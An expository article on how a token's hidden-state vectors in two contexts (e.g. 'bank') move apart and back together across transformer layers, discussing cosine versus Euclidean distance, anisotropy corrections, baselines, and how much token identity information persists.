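# How a token's internal representation diverges and converges across layers in different contexts

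## One token, two contexts: what is followed through the layers

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text, or token, comes next or is missing. Most current ones are transformers, which hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revise it in a series of steps called layers. The vector starts out the same, or almost the same, wherever the token occurs, but by the last layer it also depends on the surrounding text. Researchers can read the vector after every layer, so they can measure how the vectors for one token in two different texts move relative to each other. The two vectors may only move apart, or they may move apart and later come closer again. Published findings differ, partly because the studies use different distance measures, kinds of model and definitions of "the same".

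### From text to vectors and back

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model first looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This row is the starting vector h(0), and the vector at the same position after layer l is the hidden state h(l), with L denoting the last layer.

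*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) divides each layer into attention and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention consists of several "heads" that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the hidden state at one position and a key vector at every position that position can attend to, then takes the dot product of the query with each key. It scales these scores and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number and multiplies by another matrix. It works on one position at a time, so only attention can move information between tokens.

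Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes as a single line:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output and m(l) the MLP output. Unrolled over all layers, the last hidden state is h(0) plus every update since. This running sum is the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the parts of a standard transformer have no other channel between layers and positions. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, compares it to an assembly line on which each module makes a small adjustment.

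Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Modern models normalise only the copy that each part takes in and leave the sum unchanged. Early transformers, including BERT, normalise the output of each block, so the plain sum does not hold exactly for them.

At the end, an unembedding matrix turns h(L) into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

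### Following "bank" through two sentences

The ordered sequence h(0), h(1), …, h(L) for one token in one text is its trajectory. Other papers use the word a little differently. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) averages over all the tokens in a prompt and follows that average through the layers. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, averages over a whole corpus, and the path for "dog" runs through the positions just before "dog", where the model is about to predict it. Quemy averages because individual trajectories depend on context and are most likely unique, which makes them hard to treat statistically, but a comparison of two occurrences is meant to measure that dependence on context.

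"Bank" means different things in "The fisherman sat on the bank" and "The cashier worked at the bank". Running a model on each sentence gives a vector at "bank" after every layer, and the distance between the two vectors can be plotted against depth. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) does this for GPT-2-Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). It measures cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It uses between 156 and 167 pairs per model for words with unrelated meanings, and a smaller set for words such as "mouse", whose meaning has spread from the rodent to the computer device.

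At layer 0 there is little or nothing to tell the two occurrences apart, since both start from the same row of the embedding matrix. Llama and Qwen use rotary position encoding, which brings in word order only inside attention, so for them the distance is exactly zero. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the token vector at the start, the arrangement that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. "Bank" is the sixth word of both sentences, so the distance is still zero if the tokenizer keeps "fisherman" and "cashier" whole. If it splits one of them, "bank" shifts by a place and the two vectors differ by the gap between two neighbouring position vectors. (Plots need some care here. Quemy counts thirteen states for a twelve-layer model, with the embedding as state 0, whereas Scott and colleagues number GPT-2's twelve layers 0 to 11. A curve's first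 point is not always the embedding.)

Both streams start from the same h(0), so their difference at layer l is the sum of the differences between their updates so far. Attention must create the first difference, by drawing on "fisherman" and "sat" in one sentence and on "cashier" and "worked" in the other. The MLP cannot bring in context itself, but it can enlarge, shrink or reshape a difference that attention has already made.

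The words that attention can use depend on the type of model. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen are causal models, in which a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the text before it. BERT is a masked model, which uses text on both sides and learns by restoring hidden or altered tokens. *Retrieval Backward Attention without Additional Training* (2025) points out that appending text changes the vectors of all the preceding words in a BERT-type model but none of them in a GPT-type model.

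In a causal model, the cue has to come before the word. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, give the example of two sentences that both open with "She loves summer", one going on to complain of the heat and the other to praise the warm evenings. The vectors for the shared opening must be identical. They therefore feed in the sentence twice and read the second copy, whose early tokens can draw on the whole of the first. In Mistral-7B, the two endings could be distinguished from those vectors. *RSD* (2026) shows the same constraint in GPT-2. For "make", "break" and "give", the vector at the verb separated same-sense from different-sense pairs well, while for "drive" and "stay" the vector at the end of the text did better, though on few examples.

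The condition is easy to miss. The stimuli of Scott and colleagues include "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". If the vector comes from the word's own position, as they describe, the two vectors at "pen" are identical at every layer, so this pair alone cannot produce a rise or a fall in the difference between contexts. The problem is milder in one of their "bank" sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", where only "The" comes before "bank". The vector at "bank" can differ from the one in a sentence about depositing money, but "river" comes too late to affect it. Any rise or fall for this pair therefore reflects a difference in the preceding words rather than in sense.

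### What the shape of the curve would suggest

If the distance between the token's two representations grows all the way to the last layer, that would fit a model in which context accumulates, with each layer adding more information specific to each sentence than information common to both.

Scott and colleagues instead found that the distance rose and then fell. In GPT-2, the mean distance for words with unrelated meanings was 0.069 in the first four layers, 0.215 in the next five and 0.167 in the last three. In Qwen, the medians for early, middle and late layers were 0.38, 0.63 and 0.42, with a further rise at the very last layer. This fall is reconvergence, and the arithmetic of the residual stream allows it to happen in at least two ways. Later layers may write updates that cancel the earlier difference, or they may add a large component common to both vectors, which narrows the angle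 but leaves the difference intact. Cosine distance alone can't distinguish between these cases.

We can also expect late layers to behave differently from middle ones, at least in causal models, because the vector that began as "bank" has to end as a prediction of the next word. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, decoded hidden states of Gemma-2-2B back into tokens. In a sample text, the early layers mostly decoded to the input token, the middle layers to nothing recognisable, and the last few to the next token or something close to it. By their similarity measures, the shift from input token to next token happened at around layer 17 of 26. If the last layers mostly hold a prediction, the distance between the two "bank" vectors there depends on how similar the expected continuations are. A full stop could follow "bank" in either example sentence,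 and two vectors that both predict a full stop might lie close together even though one "bank" is a riverside and the other a lender.

The distance between one token's representations in two contexts is zero at layer 0, so it cannot fall from there. It could fall and then rise after the first few layers, if those layers added shallow differences, such as the identity of the neighbouring word, and the middle layers then removed them before the predictions diverged. The nearest published case involves different tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) compared hidden states before and after rewriting code in ways meant to preserve its meaning, and in most cases found them similar in the middle layers and less similar at the output layer.

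Any of these curves needs a baseline. For Llama, Scott and colleagues compared their ambiguous words with words whose meaning stays the same, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The two uses of an ambiguous word lay much further apart, with median distances of 0.483, 0.546 and 0.482 in early, middle and late layers, against 0.113, 0.223 and 0.190 for the unambiguous words. They conclude that word order alone cannot explain the separation, and the size of the gap supports this. But both sets of distances rise and then fall, so that pattern alone does not show that the model has resolved an ambiguity.

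Distance also does not show what a difference consists of or whether it affects the output. To study the content, researchers use linear probes. They train these simple classifiers to predict a property from the hidden state, here the sense of "bank", and test them on sentences held back from training. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the vector's numbers is enough to recover the property. Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the property for its predictions.

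Activation patching tests how a representation affects the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from another. For "bank", this means saving the vector from the cashier sentence after some layer, replacing the corresponding vector in the fisherman sentence with it, and running the remaining layers. If the prediction moves towards that of the cashier sentence, the patched vector was sufficient to cause the change. If it does not move, the relevant information lay elsewhere, according to *PatchLens* (2026).

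### Four other things called convergence

The tokens *within* one text can become alike, so that "fisherman" and "bank" in a single sentence end up with nearly the same vector. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes the extreme case, rank collapse. Attention averages tokens together, while the skip connection, the h(l−1) term in the sum above, keeps them distinct. If that term is weakened enough, all the tokens converge onto a single direction. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) distinguishes rank collapse from representational collapse, which occurs as the text grows longer rather than as the network grows deeper.

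Different wordings of the same meaning can also develop similar representations. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that equivalent inputs in different languages have similar representations in the intermediate layers. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use artificial languages that share the upper levels of a grammar but not the lower ones to explain why similarity peaks in the middle layers. For paraphrases, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds that similarity clearly drops only at the last layer. These comparisons start from different tokens with the same meaning, whereas "bank" is one token with two meanings. If the middle layers represented meaning most strongly, we would expect translations to be closest there and the two "banks" to be furthest apart.

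Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of the same word in different senses with pairs of different words in the same sense, using 407 words and nine models. They measured activations inside the MLPs, not hidden states. In every model, the same-word pairs overlapped more. In GPT-2, their advantage shrank with depth, from 0.74 to 0.29 of the gap in overlap between pairs that share both word and sense and pairs that share neither.

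Comparing separately trained networks is a different question. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, holds that networks come to represent things more similarly as they grow, even across text and images. Work reviewed in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds robust agreement on which items are near neighbours. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) also uses the terms divergence and "reconvergence", which can mislead because they refer there to changes during training rather than across layers. Models that differed only in their random seed became more similar between training steps 16 and 256, diverged until about step 2,000, and then slowly converged again if they were large enough.

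Finally, a token's last-layer vector can change as words are added to the sentence. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) recompute this vector after each added word, using the masked model RoBERTa and garden-path sentences, which readers tend to parse wrongly at first. They also call the result a trajectory, but each point comes from a complete run of the model, and they explicitly contrast the method with layer-by-layer analysis. In a causal model, an ordinary word's trajectory would be flat, because later tokens cannot change its vector.

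## How to measure the distance between two occurrences

Scott and colleagues plotted cosine distance, and their curve rises and then falls. A different measure can give a different curve from the same vectors. A weakness particular to angle-based measures is that hidden states of unrelated words often point in nearly the same direction, to a degree that varies from layer to layer.

### Angle and length

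The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u·v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Angular distance is the angle itself, arccos(cos(u, v)). It ranks pairs in the same order as cosine distance but on another scale. Angles of 11.5° and 23° give cosine distances of about 0.02 and 0.08, so for small angles, doubling the angle roughly quadruples the cosine distance. An average over many word pairs can therefore depend heavily on the few pairs with the widest angles.

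Neither measure takes account of length. Euclidean distance, ‖u − v‖, is the straight-line gap between the two points, and it depends on both length and angle:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos(u, v)

Whether two occurrences appear to diverge can depend on the measure. If a layer doubles both vectors, their Euclidean distance doubles but the angle between them stays the same. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the last hidden states of different prompts in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. The distances between these states grew through the layers while their average cosine similarity hardly changed, which suggests that the vectors were mostly getting longer.

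### The first layer-by-layer measurements

Most later work builds on *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). Ethayarajh studied BERT and GPT-2, with twelve layers each, and ELMo, an older model that reads text in both directions with a two-layer recurrent network instead of a transformer. The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which the same words appear in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh kept only words that occurred in at least five different contexts.

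The main measure was self-similarity. For a word w with n occurrences, whose hidden states at layer l are h₁(l) to hₙ(l), it is the average cosine over all pairs:

SelfSim(w, l) = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(hⱼ(l), hₖ(l))

A value of 1 means that context has not changed the word's direction at all. Self-similarity does not show where the occurrences have gone, however. They may have moved towards the other words in their own sentences, or each may have gone somewhere distinct. Intra-sentence similarity separates these cases. For a sentence s of n words with average vector m(l), it is

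IntraSim(s, l) = 1/n · Σᵢ cos(m(l), hᵢ(l))

If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, context is making the vectors of words in the same sentence more similar. If both are low, each word's vector is specific to its context but still distinct from its neighbours' vectors.

Ethayarajh's third measure, maximum explainable variance, asks how well one fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's occurrences. It stacks their vectors into a matrix and takes the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the amount of spread along perpendicular directions, largest first:

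MEV(w, l) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Ethayarajh adjusted each measure by subtracting a baseline for the same layer. For self-similarity and intra-sentence similarity, the baseline was the average cosine similarity between the representations of randomly chosen words from different contexts. For MEV, it was the share of variance in the representations of randomly chosen words that a single direction explains.

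After this adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, most of all in GPT-2, where it was close to zero at the last layer. Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they have few separate senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects self-similarity more than the number of its meanings does, so a fall in self-similarity is not by itself evidence of disambiguation. Intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in ELMo and mostly fell in BERT, though it stayed above the baseline there. In GPT-2, words from the same sentence were about as similar to each other as random words.

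On average, adjusted MEV was below 5% in every layer of every model, and Ethayarajh took this to mean that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones. GPT-2's raw MEV was around 30% in layers 2 to 11, but the baseline accounts for most of that. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) later used the same measures on BERT and reached the same conclusion about static vectors.

The 5% figure is easy to overinterpret. The printed formula does not subtract the word's average vector first, but the results make sense only if the calculation did. Without that step, equal-length vectors with an average pairwise cosine of c must have an MEV of at least c. Raw MEV was below 5% throughout BERT, where occurrences of the same word had much higher cosines than that. If the calculation did subtract the average, MEV measures how much of the occurrences' variation around their average lies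 along a single line. It leaves out the average itself, the most obvious static vector. The low values would then show that context moves a word in many directions, but not that its occurrences have little in common.

### How a shared component changes the angle

Ethayarajh needed the baselines because of anisotropy, the tendency of all hidden states at a layer to point in similar directions. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to nearly 1 at the last layer. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 has occurrences that are *less* alike than unrelated words are, even though 0.95 on its own would suggest that context barely changes the word's representation.

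Cosine distance can shrink while Euclidean distance stays the same, as an example with two-dimensional vectors shows. Suppose two occurrences of a word have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are at a right angle. A later layer adds 9 to the first number of both vectors, giving (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine is now (100 − 1)/101 ≈ 0.98, and the angle has shrunk from 90° to about 11°. On a plot of cosine distance, the two occurrences would appear to have nearly merged, even though the Euclidean distance between them is 2 in both layers.

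The table below adds a third layer, in which the pair really does converge, and applies two common corrections. In this example, all the other tokens at a layer have the same first number as the pair, and their second number is 1 for half of them and −1 for the other half.

| The pair's vectors | Cosine | Cosine minus random-pair average | Cosine after subtracting the layer's mean | Euclidean distance |
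|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | −0.01 | −1 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) | 1.00 | +0.01 | −1 | 0.2 |

Subtracting the random-pair average gives the correct sign in every row. The result is negative in the first two layers, where the pair is less alike than random tokens, and positive in the third, where the pair is more alike. Its size is misleading, because it shrinks fifty-fold from the first row to the second although the difference between the occurrences stays the same. The correction treats anisotropy as a constant added to every cosine, but a cosine cannot exceed 1, so an adjusted self-similarity cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline.

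This limit affects Ethayarajh's most striking result. If random words in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine of almost 1, adjusted self-similarity there must be close to zero or negative, however close together a word's occurrences are. Dividing the adjusted value by 1 minus the baseline would remove the effect in the first two rows of the table, where it gives −1 in both. But when the baseline is very close to 1, this divides one tiny number by another, so small errors in the baseline become large errors in the result.

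Mean-centring subtracts the layer's average hidden state from both vectors before taking the cosine. This removes the shared component exactly, so the second row gives the same value as the first. It fails in the third row, where the cosine of the centred vectors is still −1 even though the distance has dropped to a tenth. Centring moves the origin into the middle of the data, so two points can lie in opposite directions from it however close together they are. The mean also has to come from a broad sample of tokens. If it comes from the two occurrences alone, the centred vectors are exact opposites and the cosine is −1 at every layer.

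Euclidean distance gives the right answer in all three rows, but only because the overall scale of the vectors doesn't change in the example. If a layer made every vector ten times longer, the distance between the two occurrences would also grow tenfold, and this would be mistaken for divergence.

### A handful of dominant dimensions

Mean-centring also assumes that the trouble lies in a constant offset. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that this is often false. Because a dot product is a sum over dimensions, the cosine splits into one contribution per dimension:

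contribution of dimension i = uᵢ vᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose representations all have 768 dimensions. A single dimension supplied 76% of the average cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer, 88% in BERT's layer 11 and 99.6% in XLNet's layer 11. The largest share in Word2Vec's older, static vectors was 3%. The dominant dimension in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

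A dimension with a large but constant value would do limited harm, since it would raise every cosine but leave the order of pairs mostly intact. So Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the same dimensions drive the differences between pairs. They deleted the top dimension, recomputed all the cosines and measured how much of the original variation the new values explained. They explained 4.6% in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 23% after the top three dimensions were deleted. Which tokens counted as similar therefore depended mostly on one to three of the 768 dimensions. Euclidean distance had the same problem.

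These numbers affect the models' predictions much less than they affect cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions of the last layer to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions hardly changed; the mismatch was milder in BERT. The dimensions often reflected punctuation and position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the cosine between tokens that opened a text averaged above 0.99, whereas the cosine between tokens elsewhere averaged 0.62. Comparing "bank" as the first token of one text with "bank" in the middle of another could therefore mostly measure the effect of coming first.

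Removing five dimensions also changed how similarity varied across layers. The average cosine between random tokens stayed below 0.25 in every layer of all four models. Self-similarity was high in every layer, including the last layer of GPT-2, where two occurrences of a word had seemed no more alike than two random words when measured with the full vectors. Much of the apparent loss of similarity in late layers therefore came from the effect of a few dimensions on the cosine.

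A gentler remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary equally. Timkey and van Schijndel compared this with three alternatives, using human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary greatly around their means. All-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions with the most variance, did poorly in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each number in a vector with its rank within that vector helped in every layer and needs no corpus statistics, but it usually helped less than standardising. Standardising gave the most consistent gains, with exceptions in the early layers of BERT.

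Those ratings compare different words, and each word's vector was an average over 200 to 500 sentences. The comparison shows that standardising brings out a word's general meaning, but it does not test whether standardising gives a truer distance between two occurrences of the same word. Averaging would have removed the differences between those occurrences.

Standardising also gives every dimension equal weight, so a dimension that varies only by a tiny amount of noise counts as much as one that carries the sense of the word. It rescales the axes without rotating them. If the dominant variation runs diagonally across many dimensions, those dimensions still rise and fall together after each is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Finally, the mean and standard deviation differ at every layer, so a standardised curve shows the distance relative to how widely tokens vary at each layer. That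 may well be the more useful quantity, but the curve can fall because other tokens have spread out, even if the pair hasn't changed.

### Clusters inside the cone

All these corrections treat the hidden states of a layer as one cloud. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that the space consists of isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, and that the vectors are locally isotropic, or spread evenly in all directions. If so, a single mean for the whole layer would fall between clusters and describe none of them well.

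Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, tested this by sorting hidden states into clusters and subtracting each cluster's own mean. They scored isotropy on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting a single mean from all the data gave scores of 0.01 in BERT and 0.015 in RoBERTa, and using twenty clusters raised these to 0.26 and 0.60. GPT-2's score stayed very close to zero, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had reported. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the two results conflict because they used different measures. After centring, GPT-2's vectors lay along a line, some pointing one way and some the other, so their cosines averaged near zero although the space was far from isotropic. An average cosine of zero between random vectors therefore doesn't guarantee that a correction has worked.

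Rajaee and Pilehvar found that removing the dominant directions of each cluster can reverse a comparison of distances. In BERT, the mean Euclidean distance between two uses of a verb was originally 14.2 when they shared a tense but differed in meaning, and 14.9 when they shared a meaning but differed in tense, so tense seemed to matter more than meaning. After the correction, the distances were 10.5 and 10.3. Part of the original gap may come from the tokens themselves, since a verb in another tense is usually spelled differently. But Rajaee and Pilehvar chose which directions to remove by tuning performance on a test of sentence similarity, which is a reason to expect meaning to matter more after the correction.

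Correcting a space until it is perfectly even would go too far. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that isotropy and cluster structure are incompatible. If the riverside and financial uses of "bank" form two clusters, spreading all vectors evenly would break up the pattern the researcher is looking for. There is also little evidence that models need such treatment. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) found no consistent improvement from methods that enforce isotropy. When measuring distance, the correction only needs to show how much of a curve comes from structure that all tokens share.

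### Encoders, decoders and the shape of the baseline

Whether anisotropy distorts the shape of a curve depends on how anisotropy changes with depth. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) compared encoders (masked models such as BERT) with decoders (causal models such as GPT-2 and Llama-2). Anisotropy was fairly level across the layers of encoders, but in decoders it followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers.

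Scott and colleagues use this result to defend their curve. They argue that if hidden states are most compressed in the middle layers, cosine distances there should, if anything, be too small. Yet they found the two uses of an ambiguous word furthest apart in those layers. They link the compression to massive activations, a few extremely large values in the residual stream.

The defence depends on what "anisotropy" means. Razzhigaev and colleagues first subtract the mean and then compute σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ², the share of the remaining variance that lies along one direction. Subtracting the mean removes the shared offset that narrows the angles in the worked example. In that example, their score would be 1 in both of the first two layers, even though the average cosine between random tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.99. We can therefore infer little about how the average cosine changes across layers from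 a bell-shaped curve on their measure.

For GPT-2, the average cosine has roughly the opposite shape. In Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements, it falls from 0.63 after the first layer to 0.46 after the eighth, then climbs to 0.89 after the twelfth. The cosine *distance* between random pairs therefore rises from 0.37 to 0.54, then falls to 0.12. The distance between two uses of an ambiguous word also rises and then falls.

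The published numbers allow a rough check on whether the fall for ambiguous words is more than this. Averaging the random-pair distances over Scott and colleagues' three groups of layers gives 0.41, 0.52 and 0.33. Their same-word distances in GPT-2 are then 17%, 41% and 51% of the distance between random tokens, so the two uses keep moving apart relative to other tokens and do not reconverge. But this assumes that their layer 0 is the state after the first layer. If it is the embedding, the shares become 16%, 43% and 36%, which is a fall in the last group. The two studies also used different texts and software. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, and the raw curve for GPT-2 is compatible with either answer.

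The case for a real fall is stronger for Llama and Qwen, since Scott and colleagues note that earlier work using an anisotropy-corrected angular score for word senses also found a late decline in those families. Plotting random pairs beside their data would still help. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) sampled random words in several Llama models and found that their average cosine similarity jumped suddenly at the second layer, then decreased. On a raw distance plot, this pattern would make any two occurrences move closer together and then apart, whatever their contexts.

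### Newer models

Random hidden states still have high cosine similarity in some newer models, but the average varies widely between models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 decoders, including the Qwen3 family and SmolLM3. At the layer where each model appeared to share most between languages, the average cosine between random hidden states was between 0.86 and 0.99. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, the average was about 0.2 for the Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 for Pythia, and it stayed roughly level across layers. The two studies have no model family in common. They also sampled differently, as the second used only the last hidden state of each prompt. A baseline measured on one model, or at one kind of token position,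 does not carry over to another.

The anisotropy of input embeddings also varies between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six large models and found about sixty times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next highest. Training settings may contribute to such differences. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and found that batch size and weight decay strongly affected the geometry of the unembedding matrix but changed the last hidden states much less. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations for anisotropy that range from the training objective and rare tokens to self-attention, so there is no agreed theoretical basis for correcting it.

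Holmström and colleagues also show that a distance can miss information the vector contains. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3, two directions held 98% of the variance at the layer they examined. They trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages a text was in from a hidden state. In layers of this kind, the classifiers performed at chance when given only the main directions, but were 96–99% accurate when given all the others, which hold the remaining 2% of the variance. Any distance that weights directions by their variance would barely reflect the text's language, even though classifiers can identify it almost perfectly from the vector. The same could be true of a word's sense. A small distance between two occurrences is therefore weak evidence that their difference has disappeared, and a probe or a patching experiment is needed to check.

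One way to reduce the dependence on scale is to compare which tokens are nearest to each vector instead of measuring how far apart the two vectors are. Holmström and colleagues used an index built on the five nearest neighbours, and centring the data changed it by only 0.003 on average. It was the only one of their four measures that still predicted how well skills transferred between languages after they controlled for model size, model family and task. They tested languages rather than word senses, and caution that a model with a differently shaped cone could behave differently.

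### What a distance curve has to report

A curve for two occurrences of a token needs a baseline, which is the same measurement made at every layer on random pairs of different tokens. The two tokens in each pair should come from different texts, as the two occurrences do. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports that hidden states within a single Llama prompt grow more similar with depth, while those from different prompts do not, so pairs from the same text would give the wrong baseline. The random tokens should also match the position of the word being studied and exclude the first token.

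The spread of the distances between random pairs matters as well as their average. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) illustrates this, although it studies the updates that layers write rather than hidden states. In Llama, updates from adjacent layers at different tokens had an average cosine of −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, even though it is close to zero. Similarly, a fall of 0.05 in the distance between two uses of "bank" in the late layers might be large for one model and trivial for another.

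Random pairs show what all tokens have in common, but they cannot separate the effect of a change in meaning from that of any other change in context. Separating the two requires a second reference curve, measured on pairs where the word has the same sense in both sentences and the sentences differ as much as those in the ambiguous pairs. Scott and colleagues' reordered sentences only partly meet this requirement, because both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so they differ less than a sentence about a river and one about a cashier.

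Studies should report raw cosine distance alongside Euclidean distance and the average length of the vectors. Together, these measures show whether the angle narrows because the difference between the vectors shrinks or because their shared component grows. Repeating the analysis with standardised dimensions, or without the few dominant ones, shows whether the result depends on those few. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the average random cosine and the number of directions that hold most of the variance. Studies should also state how they number the layers and whether the last point comes before or after the model's final normalisation, because a shift of one layer can determine whether there is a fall at all, as the GPT-2 figures show.

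## Whether the vector still shows which token was read

A token's vectors can diverge widely between contexts and still retain token identity information, which is the information in a hidden state about which token was read at its position. Suppose that at some layer, the first number in a vector depends only on the token and the second only on the context. In two different texts, "bank" has the vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5). With "shore" in its place, the vectors would be (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). The two occurrences of "bank" are 10 apart, while each is only 2 away from "shore" in the same text. But the first number is 1 for "bank" and −1 for "shore" in both texts, so it is enough to distinguish the two tokens. The distance between two occurrences of "bank" therefore does not show whether their vectors still identify the token.

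### One architecture, three training objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tracked how much information about the input token remained at each layer of a six-layer transformer that they trained in three ways. One version learned to translate from English, and they studied only its encoder, which processes the English sentence before a separate decoder writes the translation. The second, a causal model, learned to predict the next token. The third, a masked model, learned to restore a selected 15% of the tokens, of which 80% had been replaced with a mask symbol, 10% had been replaced with random tokens and 10% were unchanged. All three had the same layers, training sentences and starting parameters, and the findings held across data sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs.

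To quantify what a hidden state reveals, they used mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the token T that comes from knowing something else, C:

I(T; C) = H(T) − H(T | C)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the token before C is known, in bits, and H(T | C) is the uncertainty that remains once C is known. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, H(T) is about 10 bits. If C narrows the choice to eight equally likely tokens, 3 bits remain and the mutual information is about 7 bits.

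Estimating this directly from vectors of 512 numbers is impractical, so Voita and colleagues grouped the vectors into clusters and used each vector's cluster label as C. They collected the hidden states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors at each layer.

Information about the input token fell with depth in the causal model and, much less sharply, in the translation encoder. In the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. This test used ordinary text with nothing masked, so the token the model read was also the token it had to output. To separate the two, Voita and colleagues ran the masked model on text with random replacements. At the replaced positions, information about the token the model read declined while information about the original token grew. The top layers therefore recover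 the token that belongs at the position, which in ordinary text is also the token that was read.

A cluster label can contain much less information than the vector it comes from, and never more, which matters when we interpret the estimate for the causal model. If we sorted the four example vectors for "bank" and "shore" into two clusters, they would group by context, because the second number varies more. We couldn't tell the token from the label, although the first number identifies it perfectly. A falling curve may therefore mean only that the token accounts for less of the variation between vectors. As a check, Voita and colleagues counted how many of each vector's nearest neighbours were the same word, and the curves looked very similar. But this check also relies on distance, so it has the same limitation.

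Voita and colleagues also compared whole sets of hidden states for the same tokens using projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). PWCCA finds directions in one set that correlate with directions in the other and takes a weighted average of the correlations. The result is 1 if each set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Models trained on different objectives differed far more than models trained on the same objective from different random starting parameters. The translation encoder and the masked model resembled each other more than either resembled the causal model. They suggest this is because both use the whole sentence and both have to deal with the token at each position, either to translate it or to restore it.

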